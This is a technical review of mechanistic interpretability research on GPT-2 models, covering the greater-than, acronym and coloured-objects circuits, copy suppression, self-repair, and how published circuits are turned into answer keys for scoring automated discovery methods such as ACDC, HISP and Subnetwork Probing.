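Hanna and colleagues tested the circuit by feeding the "01" sentence through every path outside it. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's, and cutoff sharpness rose slightly to 8%. When they corrupted only the circuit instead, the probability difference fell to −36.6%.

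This test is harder than the mean ablation of the IOI circuit in one way, because it corrupts routes rather than whole components, so each MLP in the circuit also receives misleading input from everything outside it. It is also easier in that everything feeding the seven heads ran on the real sentence. The team later traced those inputs back to MLPs 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the extended circuit still reached 71.5%. They still left the inputs to the heads' queries intact, so the circuit does not explain why the heads attend to the start year.

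How the MLPs do the comparison is only partly clear. MLP 10 has 3,072 neurons, and patching most of them individually had almost no effect. No single neuron can compute greater-than, because each neuron always raises the logits of the same tokens and lowers those of the same others, and its activation only changes by how much. But the combined output of the ten most important neurons roughly separates earlier years from later ones, and the top 100 or 200 do so more sharply.

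The team also looked for a representation of the year that these neurons could read. They reduced the vectors entering the MLPs to their two main directions of variation and found the start years arranged in order, which seems useful for a comparison. However, removing those directions hardly changed performance. Removing all linearly readable information about the year from the heads' output lowered the probability difference only to 64.7%. There is thus little evidence that the model depends on the ordering, and later researchers returned to the question with feature-level methods.

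### Prompts that use the circuit, rightly or wrongly

Hanna and colleagues next asked whether the circuit handles greater-than in general or only in this sentence. They tried other prompts and used path patching to check which components the model relied on for each.

| Prompt | The model's answer | Use of the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "The [noun] started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | Larger numbers, correctly | The circuit alone recovers 98.8% of performance |
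| The price range of a luxury good, from 17YY dollars to 17… | Larger numbers, correctly | The circuit alone recovers 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | Larger numbers, correctly | The circuit alone recovers 67.8%, or 90.3% with MLP 7 and two more heads |
| "17YY is smaller than 17" | Always YY, wrongly | Other components |
| "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16" | Numbers on both sides of YY, though the sequence falls | Other components |
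| "The [noun] ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | Larger numbers, wrongly | The same circuit |
| "The [noun] lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7" | Larger numbers, wrongly | The same circuit |

The greater-than circuit works beyond sentences with the word "lasted", and even beyond years, but it isn't a general ability to compare numbers. The model fails to use it for "is smaller than", where it would help, and does use it when the correct answer is an earlier year. The circuit also makes the model tend to continue short random lists of four-digit numbers with a larger number.

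Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and real arithmetic. Their experiments can't rule out a lookup table, in which the heads deliver a number and the MLPs make the numbers they have learned to associate with it more likely. The choice of prompts also matters for anyone who uses the circuit to check a new method. The number-list prompt needs three components that the published circuit lacks, so a method that returned them for that prompt would be right.

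### Acronyms, weekdays and pronouns

The IOI and greater-than tasks each require one prediction. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) studied a task that requires three consecutive predictions, in which the model turns a phrase such as "The Chief Executive Officer" into "CEO" one letter at a time. They made 800 prompts from random nouns, such as "Wreck Vibe Zipper", so that the model couldn't have memorised the answers. On average, the logit of the correct letter was 2.22 higher than that of the highest-scoring wrong letter.

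In separate runs, the team corrupted the word whose initial comes next, the words before it, and the letters already written. Corrupting the next word showed that heads 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4 were important. These heads, which the team called letter movers, attend from the latest position to the initial of the next word and raise the matching letter's logit. Corrupting the earlier words had a weaker effect, partly through heads 1.0, 2.2 and 4.11, which attend to the previous token, and partly through 5.8, which helps carry the information to the end of the prompt. When the team mean-ablated all heads except these eight, the logit difference was as high as in the full model.

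The score is good, but the test is fairly lenient. The team computed the ablation averages over the acronym prompts themselves, so the ablated heads still supplied whatever those prompts have in common. The team also ablated only heads, because patching MLPs had shown no effect. However, in the IOI task, the later MLPs looked unimportant when tested one at a time but were necessary together.

The model needs another way to find the word for the first letter, because it has no earlier letter to go by. When the team swapped the position vectors of the first and third initials, the letter movers' attention barely changed. It changed much more when the team swapped how strongly each initial attended to the token at the start of the sequence. Attention to the start token generally falls as the text goes on, so a later head could use it to estimate position.

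Heimersheim and Janiak had suggested this mechanism in their 2023 study of how a model predicts argument names in Python docstrings. Researchers often use their docstring circuit as a test case alongside the GPT-2 circuits, but it comes from a four-layer attention-only model.

Five of the eight heads in the published acronym circuit (2.2, 4.11, 5.8, 9.9 and 10.10) are also in the IOI circuit. Eight heads chosen at random would include one or two IOI heads on average. Head 9.9 copies a name in the IOI task and a letter in the acronym task, so "name mover" describes only part of what it does.

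Some studies of GPT-2 small are less complete. In *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, Gould, Ho and colleagues report that two heads are mostly responsible for completing "If today is Monday, tomorrow is", and that their findings extend to months and numbers. In 2023 Mathwin and colleagues published a circuit for choosing the pronoun that fits a person's gender, which they presented as preliminary. It is therefore a weak standard for testing other methods, since a disagreement could easily come from an error in the circuit. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) compared three methods, one of them automated circuit discovery, for finding the components of GPT-2 small behind gender bias.

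### Coloured objects in GPT-2 medium

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) tested whether a model uses the IOI circuit for a second task. If every task had its own circuit, understanding one would reveal little about the rest of the model. Each prompt contains a solved example, then a list of three objects, such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter", and a question about the colour of one of them. GPT-2 small does badly on this task, so the study used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each.

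They first repeated the IOI analysis in GPT-2 medium and found the same kinds of heads. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the right answer's score, but negative head 19.1 in GPT-2 medium attends to the second mention of the subject and lowers the wrong answer's score, which helps the model answer correctly.

The coloured-objects circuit begins much like the IOI circuit. Duplicate token and induction heads detect that the question repeats an object from the list. "Content gatherer" heads (mainly 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15) then bring information about that object to the final position, where mover heads use it to select which colour to copy. Blocking the content gatherers' attention to the question reduced accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, close to a random choice among three colours. Doing the same to three random heads from those layers left accuracy at about 50%.

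The team then took the most important 2% of heads for each task. The two circuits contained 32 different heads, 25 of which (78%) were in both. Of the other seven, three inhibition heads and a negative mover mattered only for IOI, and three content gatherers mattered only for coloured objects.

This overlap is well above what the team found for less similar tasks. Three of the 18 components in GPT-2 medium's greater-than circuit also belonged to the IOI circuit, and all three were induction heads. A circuit for naming a country's capital shared four of its 16 components with both main tasks, and all four were mover heads. The 78% figure isn't strictly comparable with these, since it is a share of two circuits combined and these are shares of one. Merullo and colleagues also say they have no exact way to measure overlap.

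They add that in GPT-2 small, IOI and greater-than share essentially no heads. But the published circuits both include heads 5.5 and 6.9, which are induction heads in the IOI circuit. The greater-than prompt can activate such heads because "17" occurs twice and "32" follows its first occurrence. Two shared heads out of seven is not far above chance, but their role fits what the team found in GPT-2 medium.

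The team had also picked coloured objects because it seemed to need a strategy like the one for IOI, so 78% is not a typical figure for two arbitrary tasks. The overlap is also weaker in larger models. Of the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the answer in each task, the two tasks shared five in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Many of the heads in both models were still movers, so the tasks may rely on similar functions even when they use different heads.

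GPT-2 medium always names one of the three listed colours but is right only half the time. Merullo and colleagues noticed that the inhibition heads were active on these prompts but spread their attention over all the colours, so they didn't steer the mover heads away from the wrong ones. To test this, the team forced the three inhibition heads and head 19.1 to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours.

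Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and no previously right answer became wrong. Changing only the inhibition heads gave 81.5%, and changing only head 19.1 gave 78.1%. This method can't be used to improve the model at the task, because setting the attention requires knowing the wrong answers. The stronger evidence comes from the mover heads later in the model, which attended less to the wrong colours, as the IOI circuit predicts, and contributed about three times as much to the right answer. So the link between inhibition heads and mover heads also works in a task that doesn't involve names.

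It is unclear why the model doesn't set this attention itself. The team guesses that the content gatherers are too close to the inhibition heads, so the information about which object the question concerns is not ready in time.

### What the negative heads do

Wang and colleagues thought the negative name movers might help the model hedge its answers. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of these heads, 10.7, on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because it has already occurred. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The team calls this copy suppression. On an IOI sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", which has also occurred before, so the head lowers its logit too, even though "Mary" is correct.

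The team looked at cases from web text in which ablating head 10.7 changed the output most. About 80% of these cases met the team's criteria for copy suppression: the model was already predicting a word from the context, the head attended strongly to that word, and the word was among those the head lowered most. The team also tested for copy suppression in the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token puts its own logit among the ten that the head lowers most. For 95.7%, predicting the token makes the head attend to it more than to any other token.

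To measure how much of the head this explains, they removed everything except copy suppression from its direct effect on the output:

1. For each earlier token the head attends to, keep only the part of its output that lowers that same token's logit.
2. Keep this only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model is predicting most strongly at that point, and replace the rest with averages.
3. Measure how far the model's predictions move from the originals, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
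4. Compare this with the change from mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect.

Copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's effect, calculated as 1 − D(copy suppression only) / D(mean ablation), where D is the average KL divergence. This figure covers ordinary text rather than just one kind of sentence, which is unusual for an explanation of a single component. The rest is unexplained, and the team can't say exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

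Copy suppression doesn't entirely replace the hedging explanation, because the head does reduce the model's overconfidence, while most heads increase it. Training may have produced the head for this reason, or the reduction may be a side effect of suppressing naive copying. Another possibility is that the head offsets a tendency to repeat the current word, which could arise because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read and predict tokens. McDougall and colleagues leave open why the head formed.

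### Why other heads take over

The account of head 10.7 also helps explain why the model recovered almost completely when Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers in the IOI study. Researchers now call this compensation self-repair. McDougall and colleagues repeated the ablation and measured how much each later head's contribution to the answer changed. The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the repair. With the name movers gone, nothing predicted "Mary" as strongly, so these two heads had less to suppress.

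When the name movers copy a name, the negative heads attend to it more and the backup heads attend to it less. Without the name movers, the backup heads attend to "Mary" and copy it. The team tried to find the signal the backup heads react to by removing the part of the name movers' output that directly predicts "Mary", but this made little difference for most of them. Those heads must therefore rely on something else in that output, which the team didn't identify.

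Wang and colleagues had suggested that a model learns this compensation because of dropout. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. On prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport an athlete played, they compared each layer's direct contribution to the answer with the damage from ablating that layer. The damage should be at least as large as the contribution, since ablation can also disrupt later layers, but for most layers and prompts it was smaller. For example, after they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. The late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score, also lowered it less.

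McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models, which were also trained without dropout. So self-repair does not require dropout. But neither study compared GPT-2 small with a version trained without dropout, so dropout may still have strengthened the model's backup heads.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether self-repair is peculiar to tasks like these. They ablated single heads in several models, including GPT-2 small, on ordinary text and defined self-repair as

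self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit and ΔDE the change in the head's own direct effect on it. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have repaired 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed some repair, but it was rarely complete, and its extent varied widely across tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes the model overcompensated and did better without the head. The nearly complete recovery on IOI is therefore not a reliable guide to other cases.

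Part of the repair doesn't involve other heads at all. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a factor S that grows with the size of the stream. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the new factor S′ is smaller too, and the remaining contributions all count for more:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

In a made-up example, the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21, even though no later component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect may account for 30% of self-repair. Its size depends partly on the ablation method, and zero ablation can exaggerate it.

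Small sets of MLP neurons that normally cancel some of what earlier components write also contribute to self-repair. Which neurons do this differs between prompts. Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more general explanation, which they call speculative: each layer moves the prediction a little closer to the answer, so later layers change it more when an earlier one has changed it less. If so, backup heads need not have developed as backups.

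The table sets out the main studies of particular components, with the narrowest explanation each one leaves missing.

| Model | Task | Components | What the researchers tested | What stayed unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Greater-than (Hanna and colleagues) | 7 heads, MLPs 8–11 | Corrupted every route outside the circuit; about 89% of performance remained | How the MLPs read the year; what directs the heads to it |
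| GPT-2 small | Three-letter acronyms (García-Carrasco and colleagues) | 8 heads | Mean-ablated the other heads; performance matched the full model's | The role of some heads that seem to work against the right letter |
| GPT-2 medium | Coloured objects (Merullo and colleagues) | Duplicate token, induction, content gatherer and mover heads | Blocked the content gatherers' attention; forced inhibition heads onto wrong colours | Why the inhibition heads don't find the wrong colours themselves |
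| GPT-2 small | Copy suppression on web text (McDougall and colleagues) | Head 10.7 | Kept only copy suppression; this explained 76.9% of the head's direct effect | When and how strongly the head acts; why training produced it |
| GPT-2 small | Self-repair on IOI (McDougall and colleagues) | Negative and backup heads | Ablated the name movers and measured later heads; negative heads supplied 39% of the repair | The signal that activates the backup heads |

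## How a published circuit becomes an answer key

A circuit paper presents its findings as a diagram, a list of components and an account of what each one does. To score a new method automatically, researchers need a fixed list of the parts that count as correct. Writing that list involves choices that the original study left open, and teams have made different choices for the IOI circuit.

### Three keys for one circuit

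Wang and colleagues reported 26 heads, each acting at a particular token position. Conmy and colleagues, whose algorithm ACDC removes edges from the model's graph, turned the same circuit into a list of 1,041 edges. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) used 18 of the heads. It compared an AI agent's explanation of each head with the published one, so its answer key also describes what each group of heads does.

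| | Original study, 2022 | ACDC key, 2023 | Agent study, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Head at a token position | Edge | Head, with a described role |
| Size | 26 heads | 1,041 edges | 18 heads in 6 groups |
| MLPs | Outside the circuit, but left running | Included | Left out |
| Token positions | Part of the circuit | Dropped | Given to the agent |
| Backup name movers | Included | Included | Left out |
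| Negative name movers | Included | Included | Included |

The 18-head key leaves out the eight backup name movers. A method that returned only these 18 heads would find all of the 2026 key but only 69% of the original circuit. The simpler 13-head circuit that Wang and colleagues used for comparison would score 72% on the 2026 key and 50% on the original circuit. All three keys include the negative name movers, which lower the right answer's score. This puts methods that search for components that raise the score at a disadvantage. Conmy and colleagues never recovered these heads when they ran ACDC to maximise the logit difference.

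Dropping token positions makes a key easier to match. Head 4.11 belongs to the IOI circuit only at the word after the first "John", but if the key ignores positions, a method gets full credit for finding the head's effect at any position. Conmy and colleagues also dropped positions from their key for the docstring circuit, because keeping them for such long prompts would have made their experiments much slower. One head in that circuit does different jobs at two positions, and their graph can't separate the two jobs.

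The accuracy of an answer key that lists each head's role depends on how well the original researchers described the heads. Haklay and colleagues checked a head in Pythia-160M, another small language model, that an earlier study of IOI had labelled a previous token head. On 150 examples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that declined to call it a previous token head would lose a point, perhaps unfairly. Keys can also differ in which heads they include. Haklay and colleagues' greater-than key has eight heads, the seven described earlier plus 6.1.

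### Edges that nobody had tested

The IOI study's diagram has arrows between groups of heads, for example from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. To get a list of edges, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one group to every head in the next, which gives twelve edges for the four S-inhibition heads and three name movers alone. They used the diagram to decide whether each edge enters the receiving head's query or its key and value.

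Wang and colleagues patched the name movers' queries together instead of testing these twelve edges one by one, so they measured each S-inhibition head's effect on the group. If head 8.6 acted only through 9.9, the answer key would still include its edges to 9.6 and 10.0.

The MLPs posed a bigger problem because Wang and colleagues did not intervene on them when they traced the circuit. Path patching lets effects pass through MLPs, so an arrow in their diagram may stand for a direct connection, a route through one or more MLPs, or both. The ACDC graph uses separate edges for direct connections and for connections to and from MLPs, and a circuit with no MLPs would fail the task. Conmy and colleagues therefore added all the connections between the MLPs and the circuit's heads, inputs and outputs.

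A head in layer 9 comes after nine MLPs, each of which can feed its query, key and value, so that one head can have up to 27 incoming edges from MLPs. By a rough count from the diagram, fewer than 200 edges connect heads to each other, so most of the 1,041 must have an MLP at one end. Most of the IOI edge key therefore concerns components whose role the IOI study did not explain, and a method gets as much credit for finding any of these edges as for finding the one from head 8.6 to head 9.9.

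Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, made the opposite choice and left MLPs out of the comparison, because the reference circuit for IOI leaves them out. (Michael Hanna also led the greater-than study.) A method's score is therefore unaffected by which MLPs it returns, even if the task needs them. Hanna and colleagues still considered the comparison somewhat flawed, because the MLPs' role in the published circuit is unclear.

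Even the total number of edges depends on what one counts. Conmy and colleagues give 32,923 for GPT-2 small, and Hanna and colleagues give 32,491. The difference is 432, or three for each of the 144 heads, which is what one would get by also counting the links between each head and its own query, key and value.

Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that their answer key for greater-than is a compromise. In the published circuit, all earlier components can feed the queries of the heads that fetch the start year. These connections would have made up more than half of the key, so Conmy and colleagues included only the ones from early MLPs, leaving 262 edges in the key. If a method returns an edge from an early head to one of these queries, that edge counts as an error even though the published circuit allows it.

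### Counting matches

Conmy and colleagues treat comparing a method's output with the key as a classification problem. For each edge in the model, they check whether it is in the key and whether the method returns it. For example, in a graph of 32,000 edges with a 1,041-edge key, a hypothetical method might return 100 edges, 80 of them in the key.

| | In the key | Not in the key |
|---|---|---|
| Returned | 80 | 20 |
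| Not returned | 961 | 30,939 |

Three common scores use these counts:

precision = returned edges that are in the key / all returned edges = 80/100 = 80%

true-positive rate, or recall = returned edges that are in the key / all edges in the key = 80/1,041 = 7.7%

false-positive rate = returned edges that are not in the key / all edges not in the key = 20/30,959 ≈ 0.06%

A precision of 80% is far better than chance, since 100 random edges would include only about three from the key. But precision doesn't measure how much of the key a method missed, so a method that returned a single edge would score 100% if that edge was in the key. Precision also depends on how inclusive the key is, and the IOI key includes many MLP edges.

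The method's recall was 7.7% out of a possible 9.6%, because it returned only 100 edges. A small circuit always has low recall against a large key, even if it contains everything important. Recall also gives every edge the same weight. The 961 missed edges might include the main route from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers, or they might all be MLP connections that make no difference to the task.

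The false-positive rate is tiny mainly because the graph is so large. If the method had returned 1,000 wrong edges along with the same 80 right ones, the rate would still be only 3.2%, but precision would have fallen to 7.4%.

Most methods have a setting that controls how much they return. ACDC, for example, removes an edge if doing so changes the model's output by less than a chosen threshold, so a lower threshold leaves a larger circuit. Researchers run the method at many settings and plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve is 1 for a method that ranks every edge in the answer key above every other edge, and about 0.5 for random guessing. Researchers can use this area to compare methods without choosing a threshold.

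The drawback is that most of the area comes from circuits with too many wrong edges to be useful. In the example, 1% of the edges outside the key is about 310 edges, so the part of the curve up to the method's 310th error covers only 1% of the horizontal axis and can add at most 0.01 to the area. Similarly, Conmy and colleagues noticed that most of the points on their own curves came from runs that kept more than 10% of the model's edges, although they did not expect such large subgraphs to matter much for finding circuits.

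The score also depends on whether one counts edges or nodes. ACDC selects edges, but some other methods select only components, and for these Conmy and colleagues counted every edge between the selected components as selected too. Such a method can lose points for edges it never chose. They therefore calculated the areas for nodes as well. For one component-ranking method on IOI, the area was 0.789 for edges and 0.668 for nodes.

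### Errors in the key

All these scores depend on the key being right, but Conmy and colleagues expect theirs to include extraneous edges and miss some important ones. The language-model circuits contain many edges, and the full graphs contain more than ten times as many. The people who found the circuits also often reported limits to their understanding. Conmy and colleagues say these problems limit how strong a conclusion anyone can draw from their comparison.

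If the answer key includes an edge the model doesn't use, a method that correctly leaves it out has lower recall. If the key lacks an edge the model does use, a method that finds it has lower precision, because the edge is counted as a false positive. In the invented example, some of the 20 edges counted as wrong could be edges the model uses but the key lacks.

One way to check an answer key is to run it as a circuit. Conmy and colleagues did this by replacing the activations on every edge outside the circuit with activations from corrupted prompts, then comparing the results with the full model's.

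| Key | Edges | Performance of the key | Performance of the full model | KL divergence from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1,041 | Logit difference 3.24 | Logit difference 4.11 | 0.44 |
| Greater-than | 262 | Probability difference 72% | Probability difference 84% | 0.078 |
| Docstring (four-layer model) | 37 | Logit difference −1.6 | Logit difference 0.48 | 1.1 |

The model's IOI score is higher here than the usual 3.56 because the team used 50 sentences from a single template. The IOI and greater-than keys keep most of the model's performance, but the docstring key fails at its task, on average scoring a wrong argument name above the correct one. Heimersheim and Janiak, who found the docstring circuit, had suggested which connections mattered but lacked the software to test them, so Conmy and colleagues reconstructed the edges from their description. Even when they ran the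 published heads with all the connections between them, 464 edges in total, the logit difference was −0.62.

A method that matched the docstring key perfectly would therefore have found a circuit that gets the answer wrong under this test. The test isn't conclusive, since a circuit's measured performance depends on the method used to ablate the rest of the model. But it shows that a circuit can match the key without being able to do the task.

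### Overlap without faithfulness

Hanna and colleagues argue that researchers should measure faithfulness directly instead of inferring it from overlap with a known circuit. Part of their evidence comes from edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies the fast estimates of attribution patching to edges. Earlier work had found that EAP circuits share many components with the manual ones. But the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the published IOI circuit had 0% faithfulness on the task, and the equivalent circuit for greater-than had 51%.

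A circuit can contain the right nodes and still lack a connection they depend on. On subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, the team compared circuits of about 250 edges with one based on actual patching. The EAP circuit overlapped with the patching-based circuit more than one from the team's improved version of EAP did, but it performed much worse. The team thinks it did worse because it lacked the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP, which an overlap score counts as just one edge among hundreds.

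They also asked whether overlap shows that two tasks use the same mechanism, as Merullo and colleagues had suggested for IOI and coloured objects. They used nine tasks in GPT-2 small, among them IOI, greater-than and two variants of it, and proceeded as follows:

1. For each task, take the smallest circuit they had found that recovers at least 85% of the model's performance.
2. For each pair of circuits, divide the number of nodes they share by the number that appear in either. Do the same for edges.
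3. Run each circuit on the other task, with corrupted activations on all edges outside the circuit.
4. Calculate its faithfulness as (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the circuit's score, b the full model's score on clean prompts and b′ its score on corrupted ones. Then adjust for the score of the task's own circuit.

If two tasks share a mechanism, each circuit should work on the other's task. Overlap between circuits predicted this well overall, with faithfulness having a correlation of 0.86 with node overlap and 0.83 with edge overlap. But the team points out that it is unsurprising for circuits with almost nothing in common to fail on each other's tasks and for identical ones to work.

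Pairs of circuits with intermediate node overlap can differ in how well each circuit works on the other's task. One task asks for a capital's country ("Tirana, the capital of"), and another asks for a thing's category ("diamonds, and other"). Their circuits have a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit reaches a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit reaches only 0.2 on the category task. The two greater-than variants, one about prices and one about number sequences, have a similar overlap of 0.64, and each circuit works well on the other's task.

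Some of this is due to size. The category circuit is much larger than most of the others, so it is more likely to contain whatever another task needs, and it also does moderately well on subject–verb agreement and gender bias. Dividing shared nodes by total nodes gives the same figure in both directions, so that measure could not predict a difference between them. Hanna and colleagues therefore tried recall, the share of one task's circuit that the other task's circuit contains. Recall reflected the category circuit's wide reach across tasks, but it also made some tasks, including greater-than and the category task, look more alike than they were.

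The cross-task experiment is only indirect evidence about answer keys, because it compares circuits for different tasks, while a test against a reference circuit compares two circuits for the same task. The EAP results are more direct evidence. The clearest is the IOI case, in which a circuit with at least 90% of the published nodes could not do the task at all.

### Overlap as a check on completeness

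Comparing circuits with a key can still be useful because many different circuits can pass a faithfulness test by reproducing the model's score, even if they leave out components the model uses. The 13-head version of the IOI circuit is one example, and comparing it with the published list would show which heads it lacks.

Hanna and colleagues say that a circuit that is both faithful and complete should be relatively unique, so completeness is worth testing. But the test requires removing the same parts from the circuit and the model, which takes a lot of compute, and it is unclear which parts to choose. If one accepts the manual circuits as complete, one can measure overlap with them instead, which takes less compute.

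They reply that a good test of completeness, like a test of faithfulness, shouldn't need an answer key, since manually found circuits may be unreliable. The IOI circuit, for example, failed Wang and colleagues' hardest test of completeness. A method that matched the circuit exactly would also fail that test, and one that found the missing heads would score lower on precision when graded against the circuit.

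Hanna and colleagues suggest that a better comparison would weight each edge by its importance, so that missing the connection from the embeddings to the first MLP would count against a method more than missing a minor one. Researchers would then have to publish an importance score for every edge in their circuits.

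## Tests of automated circuit discovery

Researchers found the IOI and greater-than circuits by patching one path at a time and deciding at each step what to keep. In automated circuit discovery, an algorithm makes those decisions and returns a list of nodes or edges to score against the published circuit. The algorithms differ mainly in how they judge a component. Some delete it and measure the change in the output, some estimate that change from gradients, and some train a mask over the whole model at once.

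### Deleting edges one at a time

ACDC, an algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, is closest to the manual procedure. It takes a set of prompts that elicit the behaviour, a matching set of corrupted prompts, and a threshold τ.

1. Start with a circuit H that contains every edge of the full model G, and order the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. Take the first node and temporarily delete one of its incoming edges, so that the edge carries its activation from the corrupted prompt.
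3. Run H and measure how far its predictions lie from the full model's, averaged over the prompts.
4. If the deletion increased this distance by less than τ, make it permanent. Otherwise restore the edge.
5. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move on to the next node, until only the input is left.

The distance is the KL divergence D between the two sets of predictions, so the rule for deleting an edge from w to v is

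D(G ‖ H without w → v) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

Edges deleted earlier stay corrupted, so ACDC tests each edge in a model that has already lost many others. This has an advantage over patching the intact model, where redundancy can hide a mechanism completely. Suppose either of two edges is enough for the task. ACDC removes the first because deleting it changes nothing, then keeps the second because deleting it would now break the behaviour. The circuit therefore includes only one of the two edges, and the order of testing determines which. Conmy and colleagues tested later layers before earlier ones and higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. In one of their experiments, on a different model, the order did affect the result.

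A circuit can have a larger logit difference than the model it came from, so an algorithm that maximises this task metric, instead of minimising KL divergence, will favour such circuits. When Conmy and colleagues maximised the logit difference on IOI, some small circuits reached values above 15, against about 4 for the full model on the same prompts. Matching the model's value instead was unstable. In one run of an early version, the logit difference moved between 1.5 and 5.0, and when the circuit was above the model's value, ACDC discarded components that it would have kept when the circuit was below it. KL divergence doesn't have this problem, because it is zero only if the circuit's predictions are the same as the model's. It also doesn't require anyone to specify a wrong answer, so it suits any task that involves predicting the next token.

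With a threshold of 0.0575 on IOI, ACDC returned nine heads, all among the 26 in the published circuit. The run took eight minutes on one GPU because the team didn't split the heads into query, key and value inputs. The nine heads can do the task, and they include S-inhibition heads and name movers. The paper is inconsistent about previous token heads, listing them among the nine in one passage and among the missing classes in another.

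The best-known result is for the greater-than task. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, and all 68 were among the 262 edges in the manual circuit. A random choice of 68 edges would have included about one from that circuit, so chance doesn't explain the agreement. The 68 edges covered all five types of component that the manual study described, and included a path from the first MLP through the middle-layer heads to the late MLPs. But ACDC missed the other 194 edges in the manual circuit, so its recall was only 26%.

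### How much the settings matter

A single run can look good because of a well-chosen threshold, so Conmy and colleagues also compared ROC curves over many thresholds. They adapted two older pruning methods for the comparison.

Subnetwork Probing, which Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced in 2021, learns a mask that gives each component a number between 0 and 1. This number sets the mix of the component's clean and corrupted activations. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together to keep the predictions accurate while masking as many components as possible. The method then rounds each number to 0 or 1. The original version also trained a probe for linguistic information, which Conmy and colleagues dropped.

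Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP), from a 2019 paper by Michel, Levy and Neubig, gives each component C a score and keeps the highest-scoring ones. In the adapted version, the score is

I(C) = average over prompts of | (C(x) − C(x′)) · ∂F/∂C |

Here C(x) and C(x′) are the component's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts, and F is the metric. The HISP score is the absolute value of the attribution patching estimate, so its results give an early indication of how well gradient estimates recover these circuits.

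The table gives the area under the ROC curve for edges. "Corrupted" and "zeros" refer to what the method puts in place of a deleted component's activation.

| Task | Criterion | Replacement | ACDC | Subnetwork Probing | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | KL divergence | Corrupted | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| IOI | Logit difference | Corrupted | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| IOI | KL divergence | Zeros | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
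| Greater-than | KL divergence | Corrupted | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Greater-than | Probability difference | Corrupted | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Greater-than | KL divergence | Zeros | 0.701 | 0.163 | 0.693 |

With KL divergence and corrupted activations, ACDC comes first on both tasks. It also comes first when the team scores nodes instead of edges, with 0.880 on IOI and 0.890 on greater-than. In the other rows, the order often changes. On IOI, the best ACDC setting beats the best HISP setting by only 0.033, whereas changing ACDC's settings moves its area by 0.33. HISP's area varies much less. For someone studying a new task with no known circuit to check against, this sensitivity to settings matters more than which method won, because they would have to choose settings without knowing which ones work.

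Conmy and colleagues recommend KL divergence, partly because it recovered several published circuits. This is a reasonable way to choose a metric, but it means they used the same circuits to help select the metric and then to measure how well it worked. They say the results vary too much between tasks to support a general conclusion about the best method.

On the greater-than task, the run that returned 68 correct edges used the probability difference, yet ACDC's area under the curve with that metric is only 0.461, apparently worse than guessing. This may be partly because the team joined the points from different runs with "pessimistic" steps, in which the true-positive rate stays flat until the next run's false-positive rate. If a method had produced only the 68-edge circuit and the complete graph, its curve would have stayed at 26%, giving an area of 0.26 even though all 68 edges were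 correct. An area below 0.5 can therefore mean that a method returned few useful circuits of intermediate size, not only that it tends to select wrong edges.

The same study includes a test that doesn't need a published circuit for comparison. The team ran all three methods on a trained two-layer model and on a version with permuted weights, which should have no mechanism for the task. HISP and Subnetwork Probing with zeros still found subgraphs of the permuted model that improved the score. The team took this as some evidence that these two methods are more prone to finding circuits that don't exist, an error that comparison with a published circuit can easily miss.

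### The missing negative heads

The nine-head IOI circuit lacks the negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, which lower the correct answer's logit. If ACDC maximises the logit difference, it will always omit these heads. Deleting a negative head's edge to the output raises the logit difference, so ACDC makes the deletion permanent at any threshold.

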